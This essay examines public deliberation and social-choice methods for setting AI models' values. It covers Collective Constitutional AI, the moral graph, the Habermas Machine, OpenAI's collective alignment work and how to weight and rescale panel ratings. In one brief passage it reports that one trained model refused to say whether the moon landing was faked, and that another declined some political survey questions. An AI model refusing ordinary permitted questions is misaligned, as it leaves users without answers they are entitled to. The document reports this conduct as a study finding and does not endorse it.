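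Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score, which Polis calls group-aware consensus, was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.72. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723, just above that example. They chose 95 because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 ideas and they wanted to compare models trained on documents of similar length. This was sensible for an experiment, but it made the level of agreement a principle needed depend on the length of Anthropic's constitution.

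*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose govern everyone. The scoring gives some protection against that by counting both groups equally. One group was nearly twice the size of the other, so each member of the smaller group had nearly twice the influence. But this protects only the groups the software finds. If a tenth of each group strongly objects to a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the statement scores 0.81 and goes into the constitution.

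The organisers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's version shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The model trained on it did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But it seems to have declined more often to answer survey questions about political opinions.

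These differences are consistent with those between the documents, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) says that nobody had yet investigated whether a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The organisers also included each principle independently of the others and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

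### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) considered the public's principles, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities," too vague to guide a model. They wanted to find out what people care about in a particular situation, and which values people regard as improvements on others.

Researchers recruited 500 Americans, each of whom chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked the participant what an assistant should pay attention to when replying, and condensed the answers into a "values card" that the participant could edit. Participants then read three computer-written stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority said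 yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The typical participant spent 15 minutes on the process.

The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other values that rank highly. The most common value among women who had considered an abortion was "informed autonomy". It rose to the top under PageRank as more votes came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. However, this result covers only one value on one question, and some participants might reject the value judgment that these women are the experts on abortion advice.

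After seeing where their own value had ended up on the graph, 89 per cent of participants thought its position was fair. About 70 per cent said they learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they gained respect for the other participants. These are good results for a divisive topic. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a "yes" may partly reflect good storytelling. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones. The graph is a new kind of document, but they had not yet tested a model trained on it, so the trial provides no evidence about how an AI system would behave under it.

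### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named their system after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

Participants usually worked in groups of five. Each spent five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system then used these predicted rankings in a simulated election, with a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants ranked the best drafts themselves, wrote private criticisms of the winner and ranked a set of revised drafts.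 Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised winner. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

In one experiment, a participant in each of 75 groups acted as mediator and wrote a statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were trained and promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a further experiment, they ranked revisions that took the criticisms into account above revisions that ignored them.

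People's opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five can move the score by 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to roughly one extra person joining the larger side in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

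Unlike the IDEA study, this study had a control group, in which participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Their score didn't change, so seeing other people's views was not enough to bring them together. The machine may not have been essential, though, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement.

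Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that assemblies normally include. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly produced group statements about public policy, and a developer would still have to turn such statements into rules or training examples before they could affect a model.

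The experiments have greatly influenced later proposals, but the evidence is still narrow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there has been much speculation but relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

### Trials and proposals since 2025

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project, which informed the company's Model Spec, worked alone. They lived in 19 countries. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

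OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted proposals. In the other, a language model looked for patterns and tested whether its proposed wording would improve agreement with the participants. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it can handle many more participants.

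OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered risks such as mass political manipulation, which a participant judging a single reply had little reason to think about. So the deliberation took place among OpenAI's staff. A panel that had heard about those risks might have changed its answers or disagreed with OpenAI about the risks. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted their answers.

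A 2026 trial on social care in the London borough of Camden combines a large consultation with a small assembly. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first two of the trial's four phases. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. The organisers then randomly selected 41 of those residents to reflect the borough's population, and the group met in three online sessions. In the third phase, the wider public comments on the group's ideas, and in the fourth, the 41 residents meet again to reach their conclusions.

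Discussion tends to be less equal inside the teams that build AI systems. Chiang and colleagues found in interviews that one person or role usually had the final say over the criteria that an automated grader would apply. One participant said that the people in charge had "just picked some" of the experts' requirements that they thought a language model could meet. Chiang and colleagues built a tool that lets several evaluators propose changes to the criteria, attach examples and see why they disagree. Such a tool makes it easier to see who overruled whom, but the team still has to decide who has the authority to overrule others.

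There are also several plans for citizens' assemblies on AI. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would receive three months of briefings and then choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues for an assembly that represents humanity as a whole and is independent of governments and AI companies, though its subject would be the speed of AI development. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for local and global assemblies, was still designing its toolkit for community assemblies in September 2026.

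### Judging a discussion about values

Agreement is the easiest result to measure but one of the least informative, because a panel can reach it in several ways. Its members may have come to understand one another better, they may have got tired, or the organisers may have dropped the difficult question. Organisers therefore need other evidence that a discussion about values went well.

One kind of evidence is whether people changed their minds because of what they learned. Organisers can test members' knowledge before and after the discussion, and check whether those who learned most also changed their views most. They can also compare the panel with similar people who received the same briefing but did not discuss it. The Habermas Machine experiments included a comparison group, but the system does not check facts, so a persuasive but false claim could shift someone's opinion. If clinician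 1 raises her rating of policy A after hearing that users rarely take unsuitable treatments, organisers should find out whether that is true before counting her new rating as an improvement.

Whether a change of opinion lasts also matters, because people who drop a view after the discussion may have expressed it out of politeness. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after the discussions. Their virtual assembly ran for three weeks but discussed different questions each week, so its results don't show whether the changes lasted.

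Organisers can also ask the losing side whether it accepts the outcome. The moral graph's 89 per cent for fairness is a start, but it includes people whose values did well. A developer should report the losing side's answers separately. Suppose a panel much larger than seven split in the same four-to-three ratio, and 95 per cent of the majority but only 40 per cent of the minority were satisfied. The overall figure would be about 71 per cent, which would hide the minority's dissatisfaction. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a group statement as a fair record of a disagreement that they expect to continue. Such acceptance is valuable, but it does not show the developer which policy to choose.

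The most theoretical test concerns the structure of the disagreement. John Dryzek and Christian List argued in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003) that discussion can help people agree on what they are disputing, even if they still disagree about the answer. If the panel comes to see its question as how directly the assistant should advise users, the policies lie on a line from A (recommend) through B (lay out options) to C (refer). A member's ranking is "single-peaked" on this line if she likes policies less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. Ranking the policies A, B, C fits this pattern, but a member might instead rank them A, C, B, perhaps because she thinks a list of options leaves a frightened user to decide alone, and that ranking is not single-peaked.

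If every ranking is single-peaked on the same line and the number of members is odd, the middle member's favourite policy beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. This rules out a voting cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested the idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in moderated groups, question experts and answer the questionnaire again. For each set of options, the researchers found the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. This share tended to rise after deliberation, and rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed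 to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about the best option did not generally increase.

This is good evidence that discussion can lead people to arrange their disagreement along one line without removing it. The Habermas Machine experiments can't add much to this evidence, because their before-and-after questions used a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which puts everyone on one line from the start. A shared line also isn't always a good sign. If the facilitator introduces the topic as a choice between more and less caution, a member who cares mainly about being treated with respect may accept that description because nobody offered another.

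### Pressure, framing and cost

Critics of group discussion worry that members may adopt the majority's view to avoid standing out, which makes opinion look more united than it is. Anonymous final answers, as in Delphi and IDEA, reduce this pressure, and so does writing privately to a mediator. Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority. Even so, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. These figures don't show whether the majority had better arguments or exerted more pressure.

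Confident speakers can also leave others silent. Demos compared discussions led by trained facilitators with discussions that residents ran themselves, with automatic prompts for anyone who had been silent. The residents improved with practice. Between 83 and 93 per cent said they had opportunities to share their views in the sessions they ran, but this doesn't show that they all spoke. There were still long silences, and one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word", apparently because they were nervous. For a panel of patients and clinicians, a human facilitator is probably worth the money, because patients may hesitate to contradict a doctor.

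Organisers can steer the result. In Collective Constitutional AI, they wrote the opening statements, merged similar ones by hand and turned them into instructions for the model. Frazier would have experts in government and industry compile his council's training materials, which gives the industry a say in what the council learns about it. Replacing the facilitator with a language model doesn't remove the risk. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved in the direction that the machine's statements favoured and found no significant relationship, but they tested only one model, on questions chosen to avoid provoking offensive comments. Organisers can reduce the risk by publishing the materials, letting opposing sides review them and running the same question with different facilitators or models. If the panel reaches much the same conclusion each time, the framing probably didn't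 decide it.

A language model can also draft a statement in seconds, whereas the human mediators needed several minutes, and software can run any number of small groups at once. This makes it practical to consult many more people, but they may lose some of what they would get from an assembly. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation leaves out body language and the chance to form relationships. In Camden, participants got to know one another on video before moving to audio-only groups, and several said they would have preferred to stay on video.

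A small, expensive discussion also can't represent the public on its own. If opinion is evenly divided, a random sample of 41 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Deliberating over several sessions also makes those 41 people's views differ from everyone else's. Demos deals with this by taking the group's ideas back to other residents. A developer who skips that step should describe the result as what an informed group concluded, since most users will never have heard the arguments.

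### The disagreement that remains

Even the most successful of these discussions, which used the Habermas Machine, left about 61 per cent of the groups in the first set divided. Organisers could keep the members talking until they agree, but this still weights them. Suppose a patient who gave policy A 10 points and a clinician who gave it 0 talk until they settle on 7. This is the same as taking a weighted mean, with weights of 0.7 for the patient and 0.3 for the clinician. Hanea and colleagues call this "self-weighting" and advise against it, partly because nobody can check or reproduce it. The patient may have gained the larger weight by having better reasons or by being more stubborn.

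Mediation by a language model produces hidden weights too. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to each group statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, their weight rose to 0.36. On these averages, each person in the minority had about 1.4 times the influence of each person in the majority. No organiser chose this ratio. The simulated election gave every participant an equal vote, so the extra weight came from the criticisms and the model's response to them. This may still be a good way to treat minorities, and participants did prefer the revised statements.

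The choice of how to combine the ratings matters even when the disagreement has the single-peaked structure that Dryzek and List hoped for. All seven members of the health panel already have single-peaked rankings on the line from A to C. Four of them like A best and three like C best, so A wins every head-to-head vote by four to three. But B has the highest average rating, at 6.0, compared with 5.4 for A and 4.1 for C. If the developer gives equal weight to each of the four groups (patients, clinicians, carers and managers) instead of each person, every head-to-head vote is a tie. More discussion might change the ratings, but it can't settle whether the developer should count people or groups, or use votes or averages.

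Frazier's council would face the same problem. If each of its 100 members voted for three constitutions and the three with the most votes won, a united bloc of 51 could choose all of them. A proportional rule would guarantee a united bloc of 34 one of the three.

Bachmann and colleagues expect different groups to deserve different weights at different stages of development, and suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts might set those weights. That would be more democratic than leaving the decision to the developer. But the council's members may disagree too, so somebody will have to decide in advance how much each member's vote counts. The members could rate how much they respect one another's judgment and derive weights from the ratings, but they would first have to accept that method. Organisers should therefore fix the weights and the pooling rule before the discussion begins,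 when nobody yet knows whom they will favour, and tell the members what they are.

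## Equal weights

Equal weights are the easiest to announce before a discussion begins. Organisers who choose them don't need to test the members or have a theory of expertise. They still have to decide what to weight equally, and whether one member's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's.

### Equal standing

The main argument for equal weights is that all adults have equal moral standing. If the hospital manager's ratings counted twice, his view of what the assistant owes its users would matter twice as much as a patient's, and defenders of equality hold that no adult is entitled to that advantage over another. Democratic theory rests on the same idea. Ingham (2013) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought a democracy must keep responding to the preferences of its citizens, "considered as political equals".

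Equal weights do not give everyone an equal result. If the developer adopts policy A (recommend a treatment), the patients get what they wanted and the clinicians do not. But the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that the outcome of a vote doesn't show whether the procedure was egalitarian. He asks whether the result could change if people swapped sides while the number of people on each side stayed the same. It could under plural voting, which gives some people extra votes, but not under one person, one vote.

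The Rae-Taylor theorem, set out in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, also supports equal weights on utilitarian grounds. Suppose each voter gains 1 unit of utility if the decision matches their vote and 0 if it doesn't, and is equally likely to favour either of two options. Majority rule then gives every voter the highest expected utility. People who don't yet know which side they will be on therefore have a selfish reason to accept equal votes, provided they all have the same amount to gain or lose.

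### May's theorem

Social choice theorists call Christiano's test *anonymity*. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, made it one of the conditions of a theorem about choices between two options. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the theorem has four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
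- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters swap votes with one another.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and some voters move towards it, while nobody else changes, it wins.

May proved that a rule satisfies all four conditions if and only if it is majority rule.

The health panel example shows why. Suppose a rule meets the conditions, but A does not win when four members prefer A to C and three prefer C to A. By anonymity, it doesn't matter which four. By neutrality, C does not win when four members prefer C and three prefer A, so A either wins or ties. If one of C's supporters then switches to A, positive responsiveness requires A to win. But A now has exactly four supporters, which contradicts the assumption. So A must win with four supporters and, by positive responsiveness, with five,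 six or seven.

The theorem assumes that votes should be equal rather than proving it, because anonymity is one of its premises, and May wrote that a more usual name for that condition is "equality". The theorem shows how little else a person has to accept before majority rule is the only option left. It also identifies which conditions other rules violate. Unequal weights violate anonymity. A rule that lets the assistant recommend treatments only if two thirds of the panel agree violates neutrality, because it favours the status quo, but it still treats the members alike. Dasgupta and Maskin extend the approach to more than two options. They use anonymity and five other conditions, and find that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies them all wherever any rule can.

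Some people who value equality reject anonymity as too strict. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2021) describes nine voters divided in numerical order into three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives decide by majority. If voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B, the first two counties back A and it wins. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, the second county changes sides and B wins with only four supporters. This violates anonymity because the result depends on who cast which vote. Yet no voter has a special role, since the counties are the same size and anyone could exchange places with anyone else by relabelling the counties and their residents.

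Bartholdi and colleagues call a voting rule equitable if every voter has the same role in it. Small groups can prevail under such rules. Among 10,000 voters, some equitable rules would let a well-placed group of about 200 decide the result, though none would let fewer than 100 do so. If every pair of voters must also have the same role as every other pair, then for most large electorates majority rule is again the only neutral and responsive rule. Equality of roles is a reasonable goal, but a developer who relies on it should check how small a winning group could be.

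### A principle or a fallback

Some people give members equal weights because the members have equal standing. They would keep those weights even if they learned that one member reasons better than another. Others choose equal weights only because nobody has shown a reason to favour any member, so they should change the weights if someone finds one.

Equal weights are a mathematically sound fallback when members are estimating something. Suppose two members make independent estimates of the same quantity, and their errors average zero but have variances of 1 and 4. Organisers who know which member is better can give her a weight of 0.8, which cuts the variance of the pooled error to 0.8. Equal weights give 1.25. If the organisers guess blindly which member is better, the variance is 0.8 when they are right and 2.6 when they are wrong, so it averages 1.7, which is worse than with equal weights.

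This reasoning assumes there is a true answer that members can get wrong. So does Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes on factual questions. If jurors vote independently and each has the same probability of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows when that probability is above one half, and less reliable when it is below. A moral realist could apply the theorem to a value question, but has no record of past answers to show whether the members' probability of being right is above or below one half.

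When no right answer exists independently of the procedure, the case for equal weights as a fallback rests on the claim that unequal say needs a justification and equal say does not. That claim is plausible, but the organisers can't decide from ignorance alone whether to weight members or groups equally. If they have no reason to favour any member or any group, they could give each of the seven members a seventh of the weight, or give each of the four groups a quarter, in which case the one manager has three times the weight of each of the three patients.

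### Equal per what?

The table applies three units to the ratings in the running example. The last row assumes that organisers counted comparisons instead of people, and that each clinician made 100 comparisons and each of the other members made 20.

| Unit counted | Patients' share | Clinicians' share | Carer's share | Manager's share | A: recommend | B: lay out options | C: refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
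| Person | 43% | 29% | 14% | 14% | 5.43 | 6.00 | 4.14 |
| Group | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.54 | 6.29 | 4.83 |
| Comparison | 20% | 67% | 7% | 7% | 2.80 | 5.73 | 6.73 |

B wins whether the developer weights people or groups equally, but A and C swap ranks. That swap would matter if B proved too hard to build and C were the only safe fallback. If the developer weights comparisons equally instead, C wins outright.

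Giving each group equal weight makes sense if each has a distinct claim that its numbers on the panel don't reflect, such as professional responsibility for the outcome. But the result can depend on how the organisers draw the groups. If they put the carer with the patients as "users" and the manager with the clinicians as "professionals", the means become 4.79 for A, 6.00 for B and 4.71 for C, and A is ahead of C again. Organisers who are free to choose the panel can avoid much of the argument by making the groups the same size, because the per-person and per-group means are then identical.

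When a developer trains a reward model on one pool of comparisons, each comparison counts equally by default, so people who make more comparisons get more weight. Hardly anyone would defend this as a principle. Suppose the members make the numbers of comparisons given above, all between A and C, and always choose in line with their ratings. Four of the seven prefer A, but A wins only 80 of the 300 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices puts A about 1.0 points below C. If each member made 20 comparisons instead, it would put A about 0.3 points above C.

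*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much of the training data each person supplied from how much that person's welfare should count. The usual method merges the two. The paper assumes that everyone's preferences depend on the same features of a response, but that people weight those features differently. If annotators always choose what they prefer, and each annotator's share of the labels doesn't vary from question to question, then training on the pooled labels has the same expected effect as picking one annotator at random, with probability equal to their share of the labels, and following that person's preferences. In the invented example, the person picked would be a clinician two times in three.

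Pooling data without names therefore doesn't satisfy anonymity in May's sense. If a clinician and a patient exchanged opinions, the result would change, because the clinician's opinion appears five times as often. The developer can give people equal weight by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons that person made. But someone who made one careless choice then counts as much as someone who made 100 careful ones. It is better to ask everyone for the same number of comparisons on the same topics, and to correct only the differences that remain.

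### The problem of a common scale

Even with one weight per person, a member who uses the whole scale from 0 to 10 moves the mean more than one who stays between 5 and 7. Patient 1 rated the policies 10, 6 and 0. If she had been more cautious and fitted the same pattern between 5 and 7, her ratings would have been 7, 6.2 and 5, and A's lead over C would have shrunk from 1.29 points to 0.14. If patient 3 had done the same too, C would have led A by one point.

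The cautious patient may care less about the outcome, in which case her smaller influence is fair, or she may care just as much but dislike extreme numbers, and her ratings would look the same in both cases.

Economists meet this problem with utilities. A person's choices, including choices between gambles, determine their utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding 2 to all of patient 1's ratings raises every policy's mean equally, so the choice of zero doesn't affect the ranking. But changing the unit can change the ranking, because doubling all her ratings has the same effect as doubling her weight. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how large a unit on one member's scale is compared with a unit on another's.

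A developer who collects comparisons instead of ratings still has to decide how much weight to give each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula to describe each person separately. In that model, the utility gap between A and B is 2.9 for someone who chooses A 95 per cent of the time and 1.1 for someone who chooses A 75 per cent of the time. If the developer adds up these utilities, the more consistent person has nearly three times the influence. This treats consistency as strength of feeling, though a person may be consistent because they have a simpler view of the question.

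### Three ways to rescale

Organisers can rescale each member's ratings before averaging them. They can stretch the ratings so that the member's lowest is 0 and highest is 10. They can give every member's ratings the same variance by subtracting the member's mean and dividing by the member's standard deviation. Or they can keep only the ranking, giving 2 points to a member's favourite policy, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last.

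| Method (one weight per person) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 5.43 | 6.00 | 4.14 | B |
| Equal range | 5.71 | 6.57 | 4.29 | B |
| Equal variance | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.30 | B |
| Ranks | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.86 | A |

Equalising the range assumes that the distance between best and worst matters equally to everyone. This gives cautious raters their full influence, but also stretches the ratings of a member who barely minds which policy wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related problem with equating people's best and worst outcomes: people adapt their preferences to what they can get. A patient who has learned to expect little from doctors may be content with a policy that serves her badly. The results also depend on which options are listed. Suppose the organisers add a policy D that nobody wants, and the carer rates it 0. Her rating of C, previously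 her lowest, rises from 0 to 2.5 on the stretched scale, so her support for A over C falls by a quarter. The manager had already rated A at 0, so his support for C over A stays the same if he also gives D a 0.

Equalising the variance instead assumes that everyone's feelings have the same overall spread. This favours people who care about only one option. With ten options, a member who likes one and is indifferent among the other nine ends up with a gap of 3.3 standard deviations between the favourite and the rest, while a member who likes five and dislikes five has a gap of only 2 between the two groups.

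Ranks give every step equal weight. The carer's small preference for A over B (8 to 7) counts as much as patient 3's large one (10 to 5), and as much as the manager's still larger preference for B over A (7 to 0). A wins because four members put it first and the ranks don't record how much the other three dislike it. Ranks appeal to people who think that strengths of feeling can't be compared at all, but adding up the ranks still assigns those strengths a size, the same one for everyone.

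For a small panel, a developer could reasonably keep the original ratings and describe the points on the scale in words, so that 0 means "I could not accept this" and 10 means "this is what users are owed". The descriptions won't make members' scales identical, but they give members a shared reason to use the ends. The developer should also publish the results under the other methods, so that readers know the choice between A and B depends here on whether strength of feeling counts.

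### Comparison by convention

People compare strengths of feeling every day, which suggests that the problem has a solution. In Narens and Skyrms (2018), *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, Adam washes the dishes because he thinks Eve would mind it more. Even if they knew each other's preferences perfectly, they could not work out from those preferences alone how to convert one person's units into the other's. Narens and Skyrms argue that the couple may have settled on a conversion by convention rather than discovered a correct one.

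In Narens and Skyrms's model, Adam's trade-off constant is the distance between Eve's best and worst outcomes divided by the distance between his own, both measured on his scale. Eve has her own estimate of the same ratio. When the two constants differ, each moves towards the other. Narens and Skyrms prove that the constants converge if every round narrows the gap by an amount that depends continuously on its size. In one of their examples, Adam closes an eighth of the gap each round and Eve a quarter. If Adam starts at 1 and Eve at 3, they settle at about 1.67. If they swapped rates, they would settle at about 2.33. Depending on the rates, they could settle at any value between their starting points, and none of these values is the correct one.

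Equalising the members' ranges amounts to setting this constant at 1 for every pair without asking them. A panel could try to negotiate the constants itself, but separate bargains may conflict. If Adam and Eve agree to multiply her utilities by 2 to convert them to his, and Adam and Susanne agree to multiply his by 2 to convert them to hers, then Eve's must be multiplied by 4 to convert them to Susanne's, but Eve and Susanne may already have agreed on 3. Seven members form 21 pairs, and once six pairs that link all seven members have agreed, the other 15 constants follow. Narens and Skyrms accept that members of a large panel might not know one another's constants or report their own honestly. Stubborn members also gain under the model, since those who move more slowly end up closer to where they began.

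Bykvist and Gustafsson (2023), reviewing Narens and Skyrms's later book *The Pursuit of Happiness*, object that some comparisons between people are plainly true. If one person loves Marmite and another hates it, the first wants it more. Such comparisons can sometimes show whose preference between two options is stronger. In the running example, the carer rates A at 8 and C at 2, while the manager rates C at 8 and A at 0. If an 8 means the same level of approval from both, and a 2 from the carer means more approval than a 0 from the manager, then the manager's preference for C over A is stronger than the carer's for A over C.

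The objection shows that comparing people's preferences isn't entirely a matter of convention, and it supports describing the points of the scale in words. But it settles only cases where one person's range lies inside another's, and it doesn't establish how much stronger the manager's preference is, which is needed to calculate a mean. The convention view is useful to a developer even if it is only partly right, because organisers can propose a convention openly and members can accept or reject it before they give any ratings.

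### Stake, knowledge and numbers represented

Equal weights seem unfair to people with more at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that when stakes differ, weighting votes in proportion to stake maximises total utility. If two people would each gain 1 unit from A and a third would gain 3 from C, majority rule chooses A, for a total gain of 2 instead of 3. Stake is a serious reason for unequal weights, but the result assumes that people vote for what benefits them, and a manager who says what patients are owed is not reporting his own gain. Weighting by stake also requires measuring stakes on a common scale, which ratings lack. Defenders of equal weights can partly answer the objection by including only people whom the decision affects.

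Knowledge is a stronger reason for unequal weights on factual questions. When independent voters choose between two answers, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is proportional to log(p / (1 − p)) (List 2013, *Notes to Social Choice Theory*). A member who is right 90 per cent of the time should therefore have over five times the weight of one who is right 60 per cent. Organisers can estimate p for forecasts by asking seed questions, whose answers they know or will learn, but they can't do this for judgments about what patients are owed. With equal weights, the clinicians' medical knowledge can still influence everyone through the forecasts that the panel sees, and a member with unusual moral insight can persuade the others during the discussion. If that member fails to persuade them, equal weights will waste the insight, but organisers have no agreed way to tell such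 a member from one who is merely confident.

The complaint that equal weights ignore how many people each stakeholder represents is about whether to treat the stakeholders equally or the people they represent. Suppose the carer and the manager were delegates, with the carer reporting the average rating of 10,000 carers and the manager that of 100 managers. Treating the people they represent equally would require weights of 100 to 1, because only those weights reproduce the average of all 10,100 ratings. Bartholdi and colleagues cite a different answer, by Lionel Penrose, for delegates who each cast a single vote decided by a majority of their group. Penrose proposed weights proportional to the square root of the group's size, here 10 to 1. One person's chance of tipping an evenly divided group is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so the delegate's weight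 has to grow with that square root to give everyone equal voting power.

Neither formula fits a carer recruited by the organisers rather than chosen by other carers. Her ratings are one carer's opinion, and a weight of 100 would multiply the views peculiar to her as well as those she shares with other carers. A developer who wants carers to count in proportion to their numbers should survey more of them.

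## Weights earned on questions with known answers

To give more say to members who know more, organisers have to find out what each member knows. The best-tested method is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, in which analysts give experts a set of seed questions with known answers, score their responses and turn each expert's score into a weight. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses in nuclear safety, food-borne disease, ice-sheet dynamics and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. All of these involve questions of fact. Whether the method could also weight value judgments depends on what goes into the score.

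### The calibration score

The experts estimate each uncertain quantity by giving three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who gives 100, 250 and 600 thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below 100, an even chance it is below 250, and a 5 per cent chance it is above 600. In a recent exercise at the CDC, the US public health agency, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

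Seed questions should come from the experts' own field, and the experts should not already know the answers. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer questions whose answers will come out shortly after the exercise, and would use past results from a neighbouring field only as a last resort. For the health assistant, a seed question could be what percentage of patients in a trial that is about to report stopped taking their medicine within 90 days.

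The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5 per cent of the true values should fall in the lowest interval over the long run, 45 per cent in each of the middle two and 5 per cent in the highest. Analysts count the hits in each interval and compare the observed shares s₁ to s₄ with the expected shares p₁ to p₄. They measure the mismatch with a quantity called relative information:

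I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This measure is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. An interval with no hits adds nothing to it. The analysts multiply the result by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if both conditions hold.

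For example, an expert who answers ten seed questions and gets hits of 1, 4, 4 and 1 has relative information of 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 20 gives a statistic of 0.89, and her calibration score is about 0.83. A second expert gets hits of 4, 1, 1 and 4, so eight of the ten true values fall outside the ranges he thought 90 per cent likely to contain them. His statistic is 27.3 and his score is about 0.000005.

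| Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
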